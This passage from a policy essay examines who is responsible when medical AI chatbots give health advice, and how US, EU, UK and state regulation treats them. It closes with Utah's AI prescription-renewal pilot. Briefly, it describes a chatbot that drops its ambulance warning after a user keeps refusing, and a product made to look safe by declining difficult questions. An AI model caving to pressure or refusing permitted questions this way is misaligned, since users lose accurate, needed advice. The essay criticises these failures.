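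Developers need to take particular care with emergencies. On its help page, OpenAI tells users to seek professional help for urgent symptoms, but this doesn't help people who don't know that their symptoms are urgent. The chatbot has to recognise the emergency, or ask the question that would reveal it, and start its answer with advice to get help. DeVerna and colleagues complain that platforms treat a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours, which is too harsh on OpenAI, since it trains its models specifically on health and on when to recommend care. DeVerna and colleagues also want chatbots to answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would reduce invented facts, but a chatbot could still quote a good page about migraine to someone with a bleed around the brain.

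After release, a developer should look for harm and report it. OpenAI already tracks possible factual errors across billions of health messages a week, so scale does not excuse a developer from looking. But it monitors the answers, not what happened to the people who received them. ChatGPT can already send users an update when new medical records arrive. If a record of an emergency admission arrived three days after the chatbot had advised rest, the product could ask whether the user wanted to report that conversation.

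Liu and Liu use an imaginary mental health chatbot for young people to show how an operator might respond to a report of a critical incident. The operator would suspend the feature involved within 24 hours where feasible, while keeping crisis help available, and notify regulators within 72 hours where the law required it. An independent board would investigate the cause. DeVerna and colleagues doubt that companies will report their own failures candidly, since the companies decide what counts as a failure. They want independent researchers to have direct access to the systems, though they concede that large platforms have fallen well short of a similar requirement in EU law.

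Finally, developers should not design their systems to encourage dependence. Liu and Liu warn that affectionate, human-sounding language may encourage emotional reliance, especially among adolescents and isolated people, and may displace care from someone who knows them. Frequent use is a poor measure of success for a health product, because people whose problems are solved stop asking. Unprompted updates are harder to judge, because a message about a rising resting heart rate might help detect an illness early or might give a healthy person a new daily worry. A developer could check how often each kind of update leads to something a doctor would want to know, and drop the kinds that rarely do.

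### Hard cases

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for writing emails and never mentions health, but some customers ask it about rashes. The company did not set out to invite reliance on the chatbot for health advice, but the answers do so once it knows that people ask and lets the chatbot keep answering in the same assured tone. Liu and Liu would base oversight on what a system can do for users instead of on how a company markets it. That seems right for emergencies, when any chatbot that answers health questions should direct users to care. It would be excessive to demand a clinical trial from a company whose customers ask about a few rashes a month. Unlike that company, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of people already asking ChatGPT about health when it launched ChatGPT Health, so its duty to them began well before it had a health product.

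Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a medical product on another's model. In *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an app maker describes using an OpenAI model as an "expert longevity doctor". The app's references to medical sources come only from the model's "baseline knowledge", so they may be wrong or made up. The app is becoming popular and its maker wants to charge for it, but worries about an OpenAI rule against tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional.

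The app maker owes users the most, because it chose the persona and invited people to use it. Calling a language model an expert doctor is false, and Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that a California law in force since January forbids product names and claims that suggest a medical licence. But the app maker cannot retrain the model and may know little about its errors. Liu and Liu would make the model developer responsible for basic safety and documentation, and the company that deploys the model responsible for the interface, the safeguards and the protection of users. Under that division, OpenAI should tell the app maker how often the model invents sources, and the app maker should either connect the model to real sources or stop promising them.

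Model developers also pass duties on through their contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for high-risk uses of Claude. According to *Usage policy update*, these include human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved, and they apply only where consumers see the output. The update gives legal, financial and employment-related uses as examples, and medical advice affects people's welfare at least as much. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* recommends that a qualified professional review sensitive content before it reaches consumers. An older Anthropic policy made such review compulsory for some uses and held the business responsible for accuracy.

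A live chatbot can hardly comply with a rule that a professional must review every reply before the user reads it. No professional does this when a consumer asks ChatGPT or Claude about a symptom, so the developers have asked their customers for a safeguard that their own chatbots lack. Contracts between companies also cannot settle what either company owes a patient, who never agreed to them. For example, OpenAI's service terms make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the output, but only "as between" the builder and OpenAI.

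Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see users' conversations, fix copies already downloaded or warn the people using them. DeVerna and colleagues point out that when people run such a model themselves, only they can see what it told them. Because developers have less control after release, they have less duty to monitor the model but a greater duty to test it beforehand, since they cannot recall a dangerous one. They should also publish the failures they found so that clinics and app makers know what to guard against. If someone removes the safeguards and sells the result as a diet coach, most of the blame moves to the seller. Someone who runs the model on their own laptop has no seller or clinic to protect them, so the developer's work before release may be their only protection.

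Another hard case is the user who rejects every warning. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain, and it tells him to call an ambulance. He refuses, asks for a home remedy and tells it to stop nagging. If he understands the danger, the developer has no duty to stop him, but it does have a duty to keep the chatbot from giving in. If the chatbot says after the third refusal that the pain is probably muscular, it has withdrawn its warning, and the developer can no longer claim that the man ignored it. The Florida pastor's lawsuit similarly alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a decision he had already made. The chatbot should keep helping, perhaps by asking why the man doesn't want to go to the hospital or whether someone can stay with him, while briefly repeating that he needs an ambulance.

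When a user ignores a warning, the developer also has to consider whether the user really understood it. Illness can confuse people, and a user may be a child or may want to die. The content of the warning matters too. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT ignores "AI can make mistakes" every day, as they must to use it at all, so a developer that relies on that line cannot treat ignoring it as a considered choice.

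### When everyone counts on someone else to check

Responsibility can seem to vanish when several parties share it, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of difficult cases. It releases the model to hospitals anyway because it expects clinicians to catch nine errors in ten, leaving bad advice to reach patients in only 0.5 percent of these cases. But the clinicians have heard that physicians tested the model extensively, so they check its advice lightly and catch only three errors in ten. Bad advice reaches patients in 3.5 percent of cases, seven times the rate the developer expected, and each side can say it relied on the other. These figures are invented, but in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even doctors trained to evaluate AI output did markedly worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

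The companies' documents encourage this kind of mutual reliance. OpenAI tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and never rely mainly on its output, while its announcements emphasise how many physicians helped test its models. Anthropic tells businesses that safety is "a shared responsibility" and that committed partners are "a second line of defense", but those businesses may have chosen Claude because they regard Anthropic as the first line. Dale's offer to read his patients' chats is generous, but it makes a doctor check a product that he neither chose nor configured, during an appointment that may already be short.

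One party can take on responsibility without reducing another's. If two lifeguards each assume that the other is watching a child, both have failed. A developer may rely on clinicians to catch its product's errors only if it has evidence that they do, and it should get that evidence by testing clinicians as they use the product. It should also tell them where errors are most common, since a clinician who knows that the model tends to miss drug interactions can look for those first. Hospitals should find out what the developer tested before they decide how much checking to do, and they should give clinicians the time to do it.

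When people use a chatbot at home, usually nobody else checks its answers. OpenAI encourages users to discuss medical decisions with a clinician, but the KFF poll found that many people who ask AI about their health never do. Developers of consumer chatbots should therefore set their safety standards assuming that many people will act on an answer nobody else has seen.

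## How the law classifies a medical chatbot

A traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor about a calf that is sore and swollen after a long flight. It replies that the problem is probably a strain and she can rest it for a few days. The law may treat the chatbot as an information or wellness service, a medical device or an unlicensed practitioner, depending on who made it and what they market it for.

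An information or wellness service needs no approval from a health regulator, though its maker must obey general laws such as those against deceptive advertising. The maker of a medical device usually has to show that the device is safe and does what the maker claims. In the United States, the route to market depends on risk, as DataGuidance explains. High-risk devices need full premarket approval. A device of low or moderate risk goes through a "de novo" request if nothing comparable is on the market. Otherwise, it usually goes through a shorter premarket notification, known as a 510(k).

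US states let only licensed people practise medicine, and a chatbot cannot normally get a licence. Testing would not make a chatbot that practises medicine lawful, so its maker would have to change it or put a licensed person in charge. An app sold as an "AI doctor" might be both an unauthorised device under federal law and an unlicensed practitioner under state law.

### Intended use in the United States

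In the US, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from the maker's claims and advertising, and it can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. What a product can do matters less. A kitchen scale could weigh out a baby's medicine, but it probably becomes a medical device only if someone sells it for that purpose.

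Suppose a company builds an app on one of OpenAI's models, names it ClotCheck and advertises it to travellers with leg pain. ClotCheck is probably a device, because its maker sells it for working out whether someone has a disease. ChatGPT might run on the same model and give a traveller the same answer, but OpenAI offers it for general use and disclaims diagnosis and treatment. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. ClotCheck's maker would therefore need the FDA's permission to answer the traveller's question, while OpenAI would not, even though ChatGPT probably answers it for far more people.

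A test based on intent makes sense because a test based on capability would require the FDA to regulate search engines and encyclopedias too. But the intent test also encourages companies to be vague, since a company that states exactly what its product is for takes on a regulatory burden that a rival can avoid with a broad disclaimer. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

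It is uncertain whether OpenAI's caveat would survive a challenge from the FDA. A regulator could treat the company's promotion of ChatGPT for health questions as evidence of a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies deciding whether a tool is a medical device to consider its realistic outputs as well as their own claims about it.

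The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none of them is a generative AI device. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts UpDoc, a system cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language model function. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. It and the spokesperson may be using different definitions. The FDA has defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

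The gap between regulation and use is especially wide in mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that, as of November 2025, the FDA had authorised no AI device for a mental health condition. Yet the KFF poll found that many people already ask AI about their mental health.

### Decision support and general wellness

US law exempts even some software with a clear health purpose from medical device regulation. The exemptions cover certain decision support tools for health professionals, and healthy lifestyle products unrelated to disease. The FDA updated its guidance on both in January 2026.

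The first exclusion covers only software that makes recommendations to a health professional and does not analyse medical images or signals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights two further considerations in the guidance: whether the software supports the professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA previously expected such tools to offer several options. Under the January guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that offers only one option when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the tool meets the other conditions.

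A version of ClotCheck for family doctors might therefore escape device regulation if it showed its sources and reasoning, while the version for travellers would not. The distinction rests on the assumption that a doctor can catch a mistake and a traveller can't. Doctors are more likely than travellers to catch one, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues showed that being able to review a recommendation doesn't guarantee reviewing it well.

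The wellness exclusion covers advice on subjects such as sleep, exercise and diet. The FDA's wellness guidance applies only to low-risk products, and the agency loosened it in January. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker sells it only for wellness and meets other conditions. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalised wellness recommendations, and that the company said the feature needed no FDA submission.

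Advice to stretch during a long flight would fit this exclusion, but an opinion on whether a swollen calf is dangerous would not, because it concerns disease. ChatGPT may give both in the same conversation. If its answer about the calf falls outside device law, that is because of what OpenAI says the product is for, not because the answer is harmless.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to propose any policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

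Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance took years longer. As Covington also points out, the FDA's new discussion paper doesn't help determine whether a function is a device, so the agency could adopt every idea in it without changing anything for ChatGPT.

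For functions that are devices, the FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the function acts and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a heart disease risk score. Next are functions that direct action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care, followed by functions that act under a clinician's supervision and then functions that act alone.

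In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, functions that only provide information can differ in risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk. Severity can also matter among functions that act on their own. A system that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower-risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

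The FDA treats an answer as more directive the more specific, personal or practical it is, even if it avoids words like "should". Telling a traveller that "calf pain after a flight has several causes, including blood clots" directs her very little, but "yours sounds like a strain, so rest it" directs her to stay at home. Hall Render notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also drift from the first kind of answer to the second, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop.

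A disclaimer that a product is not for diagnosis may therefore help keep it outside device law. But once the law classifies the product as a device, telling users to talk to a doctor would do little to lower its risk rating.

The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an output. In a paper for its November 2025 advisory meeting on digital mental health, it had already written that chatbots may engage users with or without a health professional's oversight, which creates new risks. For tools that advise on the urgency of care, the FDA would count both under-triage and over-triage as harms, so a developer could not earn a good rating with a tool that sends every patient to hospital.

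### Testing a chatbot like a clinician

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question people might type. The FDA notes that nobody tests doctors on every possible patient either, and suggests borrowing from the way doctors qualify. A developer would first use standard tests to assess the device's competence, then confirm the results in realistic conditions. The developer would test the finished product, with its own instructions and guardrails, because a model that does well alone may do badly inside an app.

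According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten things that such tests could cover. Several match failures described earlier:

| Proposed test | What testers would look for |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a conversation develops, and whether it reassures people too readily |
| Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation, and also needless refusals |
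| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Communication | Suitability for people with low health literacy, and automation bias |

A test of how well a chatbot gathers information would cover cases like the "terrible headache" in the Oxford trial. The test for needless refusals matters for people with no other source of advice, because without it a developer could make its product look safe by having it decline difficult questions.

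The FDA describes five ways to confirm the results, from least to most rigorous. Developers could test the device on real patients' records, run it unseen alongside real care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its advice on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA says it might not always require a prospective study.

This choice matters for calibration because an actor following a script can show whether the device asks the right question, but doesn't have to decide whether to believe the answer. Clinicians can judge the advice, but they can't show whether a frightened patient would follow it. Only a study that gives both right and wrong answers to people like the eventual users would measure that.

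In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm raises a more basic problem. A pass mark normally comes from a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA does not discuss how a developer should write one for a system whose outputs vary. ClotCheck's maker would have to decide what share of clots the app may miss before judging whether a test result was good enough.

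Many products also rely on another company's model, and that company may not tell the product developer how the model works or when it will change. The FDA suggests that model developers could file confidential information with the agency about known failures, guardrails and updates. Product developers could then refer to this information in their own applications without seeing it. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". It would help the FDA's reviewers more than product developers, who would still not know where the model is weakest.

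### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Developers could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for signs that performance is getting worse. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, repeating the tests after each update to that model seems the least a developer should do.

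Some uncertainty is unavoidable. Suppose ClotCheck's maker tests it on 300 invented patients with clots and it sends all 300 for urgent care. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 percent, since a system with that rate would catch all 300 clots about one time in 20. If 100,000 people with clots used it in a year, it could miss 1,000 of them. A larger test would reduce this uncertainty, but only for patients like those in the test.

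Monitoring could reveal these failures, though random sampling is a poor way to find them. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 conversations a week and 1 percent involved an emergency, they would see ten emergencies. If an update raised the miss rate to 5 percent, they would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no missed emergency that week. Reviewing 200 emergencies would reveal about ten misses on average, but someone would first have to find the emergencies. The chatbot's own alerts would not include the ones it missed. Hospital records would be a better way to find those, if users agreed to share their records.

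Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model months before launch and may bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches them after they have reached patients. The trade therefore makes more sense for advice about hydrocortisone than for advice about chest pain. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it, because the agency has said similar things about other devices but been reluctant to act on them. New monitoring duties may also require new legal powers.

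The FDA is already trying a version of the idea. MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect data on real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Rival views on the FDA's ideas

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with very different advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In June, its delegates had adopted policies that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots* reports that the association asked Congress to clarify when AI tools are devices, require reports of injuries, and penalise systems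 that present themselves as licensed clinicians.

Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups are right about testing the model before release, but a hospital still has to check whether the tool works for its own patients and staff, because nobody else can do that as well.

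Device makers have mostly resisted new duties. In an earlier consultation covered in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025), their trade association, AdvaMed, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient. The American College of Radiology replied that the agency needed to update its routes to market. In another consultation, reported by MedTech Dive, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and favoured relying on makers' existing quality systems. Individual companies' views vary more. The chief executive of UpDoc praised the August paper and said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules.

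The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design around categories instead of reducing risk. This is a good point, and it applies even more to the boundary between devices and everything else, which companies already design around.

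The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It wants developers to test the system on specific tasks and report where it performs reliably and where it doesn't. This would calibrate users' trust better than a single certificate of competence, because a user who learns that a chatbot has "passed" may trust it equally with every question.

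The Chamber's most disputed request is that the FDA not presume that tools for patients are riskier. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. It would base the risk rating on how a tool's output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. That is reasonable, but it would do little to help developers of consumer chatbots. When the traveller asks ClotCheck about her calf at home, nobody reviews the answer before she decides what to do, so ClotCheck would be high-risk by the Chamber's test too.

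Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of AI companions and chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

Regulating every chatbot as a device would be excessive, since it would include an email assistant that gets a few questions about rashes a month. A narrower rule could apply once a developer knows that a very large number of people use its product to assess symptoms, as OpenAI knows about ChatGPT. Such a rule might need new legislation, but it would cover the systems that most people consult, which none of the FDA's ideas is certain to do.

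### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The label, instructions, promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation are evidence of that intention. A general chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose therefore tends not to be regulated as a device, as in the US.

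ClotCheck would be a medical device and would probably face a more demanding route to market than many older health apps did. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An untreated clot can kill, so a literal reading of the rule would put ClotCheck in class III.

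The EU's AI Act adds duties based on the technology. Since 2 August 2026, developers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty matters more for an automated voice on a clinic's phone line than for ChatGPT, which most people who open it already know is AI.

The Act also classifies AI devices as high-risk if a notified body must assess them. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems listed separately in the Act, including those that triage emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed changing device law to remove most of these duties for medical devices, so they may not all apply in 2028.

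Two of the duties for high-risk systems are directly relevant to calibration. Developers must state the system's level of accuracy in its instructions, along with foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias. But the instructions are for deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital would therefore be entitled to ClotCheck's accuracy figures under these provisions, but the traveller would not.

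The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) makes much the same distinction. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. Great Britain still uses categories derived from older EU law, which put some symptom checkers in the lowest class and let their makers declare their own compliance. Stricter rules on monitoring devices and reporting incidents after sale took effect there in June 2025. The MHRA has set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

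### State laws on disclosure and impersonation

US states have mostly regulated what users are told about a chatbot. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters. These facilities must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. In a continuing online chat, the notice must stay on screen. The facility doesn't need to give the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

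The law doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT a question at home. Where it does apply, the exception for messages a clinician has reviewed makes the notice more informative, because a notice on a message about the traveller's calf means that perhaps nobody at the clinic has checked it. A clinician should have written or reviewed any message without one. But if a clinician approves drafts without really reading them, the missing notice will give her false confidence.

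AB 489, the California law that forbids product names and claims suggesting a medical licence, does apply to consumer products, and it covers a chatbot's behaviour as well as its advertising. ClotCheck could not introduce itself as "Dr Lee" if that implied that a licensed doctor was giving the advice, but the law would not stop it from giving the same bad advice under its own name.

Illinois has gone further for therapy, with a law of August 2025 that bars anyone from providing therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, and telling users that the therapist is a machine is no defence. The law doesn't cover questions about physical symptoms, such as a swollen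 calf. It might prevent harm from bad AI therapy, but it also deprives people of good AI therapy, including those who can't find a human therapist.

Utah began with a 2024 law requiring disclosure of generative AI, which McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains. Doctors and other licensed professionals had to disclose the AI prominently before patients interacted with it, while other businesses had to do so only if the consumer asked. If a chatbot helped the traveller decide whether to see a doctor, a doctor using it had to tell her beforehand, but a company offering it could wait until she asked. The law also stopped companies from avoiding liability for a violation by blaming the AI.

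In 2025, Utah narrowed the professionals' duty to higher-risk interactions, such as those that collect health information and give personal medical advice. It also passed a separate law requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The 2024 law created a programme that lets companies test AI products with some rules relaxed, and the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals operates through it. Companies in the programme can therefore partly negotiate what counts as unlicensed practice.

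### Predictive tools in health records

For about two years, a federal rule known as HTI-1 gave clinicians information about how some predictive AI tools worked. The rule applied only to tools supplied as part of government-certified health record software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes. Healthcare Dive reports that developers had to let certain users see how a tool should be used, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintained it. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians used certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

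A new rule, HTI-5, ended these disclosure duties in October 2026. ASTP/ONC, the federal office responsible for health IT, proposed removing the AI "model card" requirements entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It planned to drop 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, to reduce costs for developers and providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

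The first reason is a serious one, because a document describing a tool's risks doesn't help patients if no clinician reads it, and a hospital might have learned more from testing the tool itself. But a lack of demonstrated benefit after so short a time is weak evidence that there was none. The government could have kept the most useful items, such as known risks, and tested whether showing them to clinicians at the right moment improved decisions. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small clinics have less bargaining power.

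### One question under each regime

The traveller's question gets different treatment depending on whether she asks a general chatbot or an app sold for the purpose.

| Regime | A general chatbot such as ChatGPT | ClotCheck, sold to travellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US device law | Outside, as the FDA now applies it | A device that needs FDA authorisation |
| The FDA's suggested axes | Apply only if it is a device | Directs action, with severe consequences if wrong |
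| EU device law | Outside if it has no medical purpose | A device, at least class IIa |
| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI unless obvious | The same, plus high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| UK device law | Unlikely to be a device | Likely to be a device |
| California | Must not imply a medical licence | The same |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | Does not apply to a sore calf | The same |
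| Utah | Must disclose that it is AI if asked | The same |

If a clinic in California put ClotCheck on its website to advise patients, AB 3030 would also require a notice, unless a licensed provider reviewed each answer first. HTI-1 would have applied only if the app was a predictive tool that came with the clinic's certified record software.

Most of these classifications would stay the same if the chatbot's answer changed from "rest it" to "go to hospital now", or if the chatbot were wrong half the time instead of one time in a hundred. The quality of the advice becomes relevant only when a product is a device and someone has to assess its safety.

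### Rules that address calibration

Disclosure laws require a notice that a machine is speaking, but the notice doesn't help people judge whether a particular answer is right. Like a general disclaimer, it may lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. It is most useful when people would otherwise believe that their own doctor wrote the message, and least useful to someone who opened ChatGPT on purpose.

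Bans on impersonation do a little more to calibrate trust. A false title gives people a bad reason to trust a chatbot's answers, so removing it should make them less likely to trust the chatbot more than it deserves. A ban cannot help them tell good answers from bad ones, because the same title would have appeared above both.

The FDA's suggested tests come closest to addressing calibration, but they are only suggestions. A device that expresses false confidence would fail one of them, and another includes automation bias. The first measures the system's calibration, which helps users only if the product conveys its confidence clearly. To protect the traveller, the FDA would also need to ask ClotCheck's maker how many users with a possible clot went to hospital when the app told them to, and how many stayed at home when it wrongly reassured them.

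The EU's high-risk duties would give deployers accuracy figures and a system designed to take automation bias into account. Similarly, HTI-1 gave some American clinicians a list of known risks. Both are aimed at professionals. People using a general chatbot at home are the least able to check an answer, but they are generally entitled to learn only that it comes from a machine.

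## Clinician review and liability for injury

When the traveller uses a chatbot at home to ask about her calf, she has to judge the answer alone. In a clinic, a doctor or nurse can check the answer first, and hospitals and regulators often treat that check as the main safeguard. If the check fails and she is injured, a court may have to decide who pays. The risk of having to pay also gives developers a reason to change what their chatbots say.

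### What counts as meaningful review

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article in a newsletter on medicine and AI, describes its terms. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if it takes place before the patient receives the output. A licensed professional must assess "the specific output for the specific individual" and be free to alter or refuse it. The office drafted the text with state legislator Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session and calls it "not set in stone".

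The draft lists five arrangements that do not count:

- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has it
- confirming that the software ran or that someone filled in a form, without judging the output
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output

The last exclusion is the hardest to enforce. Suppose a clinic gives a nurse practitioner 120 AI-drafted prescription renewals an hour, or 30 seconds each, and she approves them all. Her record would look the same whether every draft was right or she had stopped reading. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians override AI. Those records would help, but a low override rate would still be ambiguous. The clinic could learn more by adding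 drafts with known errors to her queue, blocking them from reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many she caught.

This definition is better than one based on paperwork. A hospital can avoid the label "epistemic placebo" by documenting its review process, but under Utah's draft it also matters whether the reviewer could have caught the mistake.

The draft sorts systems into three classes by what they do before a clinician decides.

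| Class | What the system may do | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Draft or suggest, but take no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision" | Suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor |
| Directive | Carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Ordering a standard blood test |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review | Renewing a prescription on its own |

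Systems in the last two classes could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract in which the state relaxes some rules for a company and audits it. Under these definitions, a system's class depends partly on the reviewer's working conditions. The same prescribing software could be assistive in a clinic where a doctor reads every draft and autonomous in one where an overloaded doctor approves drafts in batches. A hospital that cut reviewing time could therefore break the law without changing the software.

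Hospitals would also have to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which class it belongs to and which patients it is used on. They would have to specify who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, who is told about failures and who answers legal claims. Utah would require hospitals to obtain information on how a predictive tool was built and how it performs before they deploy it, but HTI-5 ends the federal duty to disclose that information, effective 28 December.

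### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah already has a pilot that could end up in the third class. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription for $4. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then recommends renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It covers about 190 medicines and cannot start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

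The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review them soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. A group of medicines can move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the state agrees. The original agreement required only 250 in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither of the later phases includes meaningful review under the state's draft definition.

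In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Without reassessment, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

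The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials could cancel it at any time if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also criticised the signatories, 11 of the board's 14 members, for acting outside a public meeting.

The state's answer was a fair reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not justify the later phases, which the board had more reason to fear. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. On 4 November, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

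### What the pilot's results show

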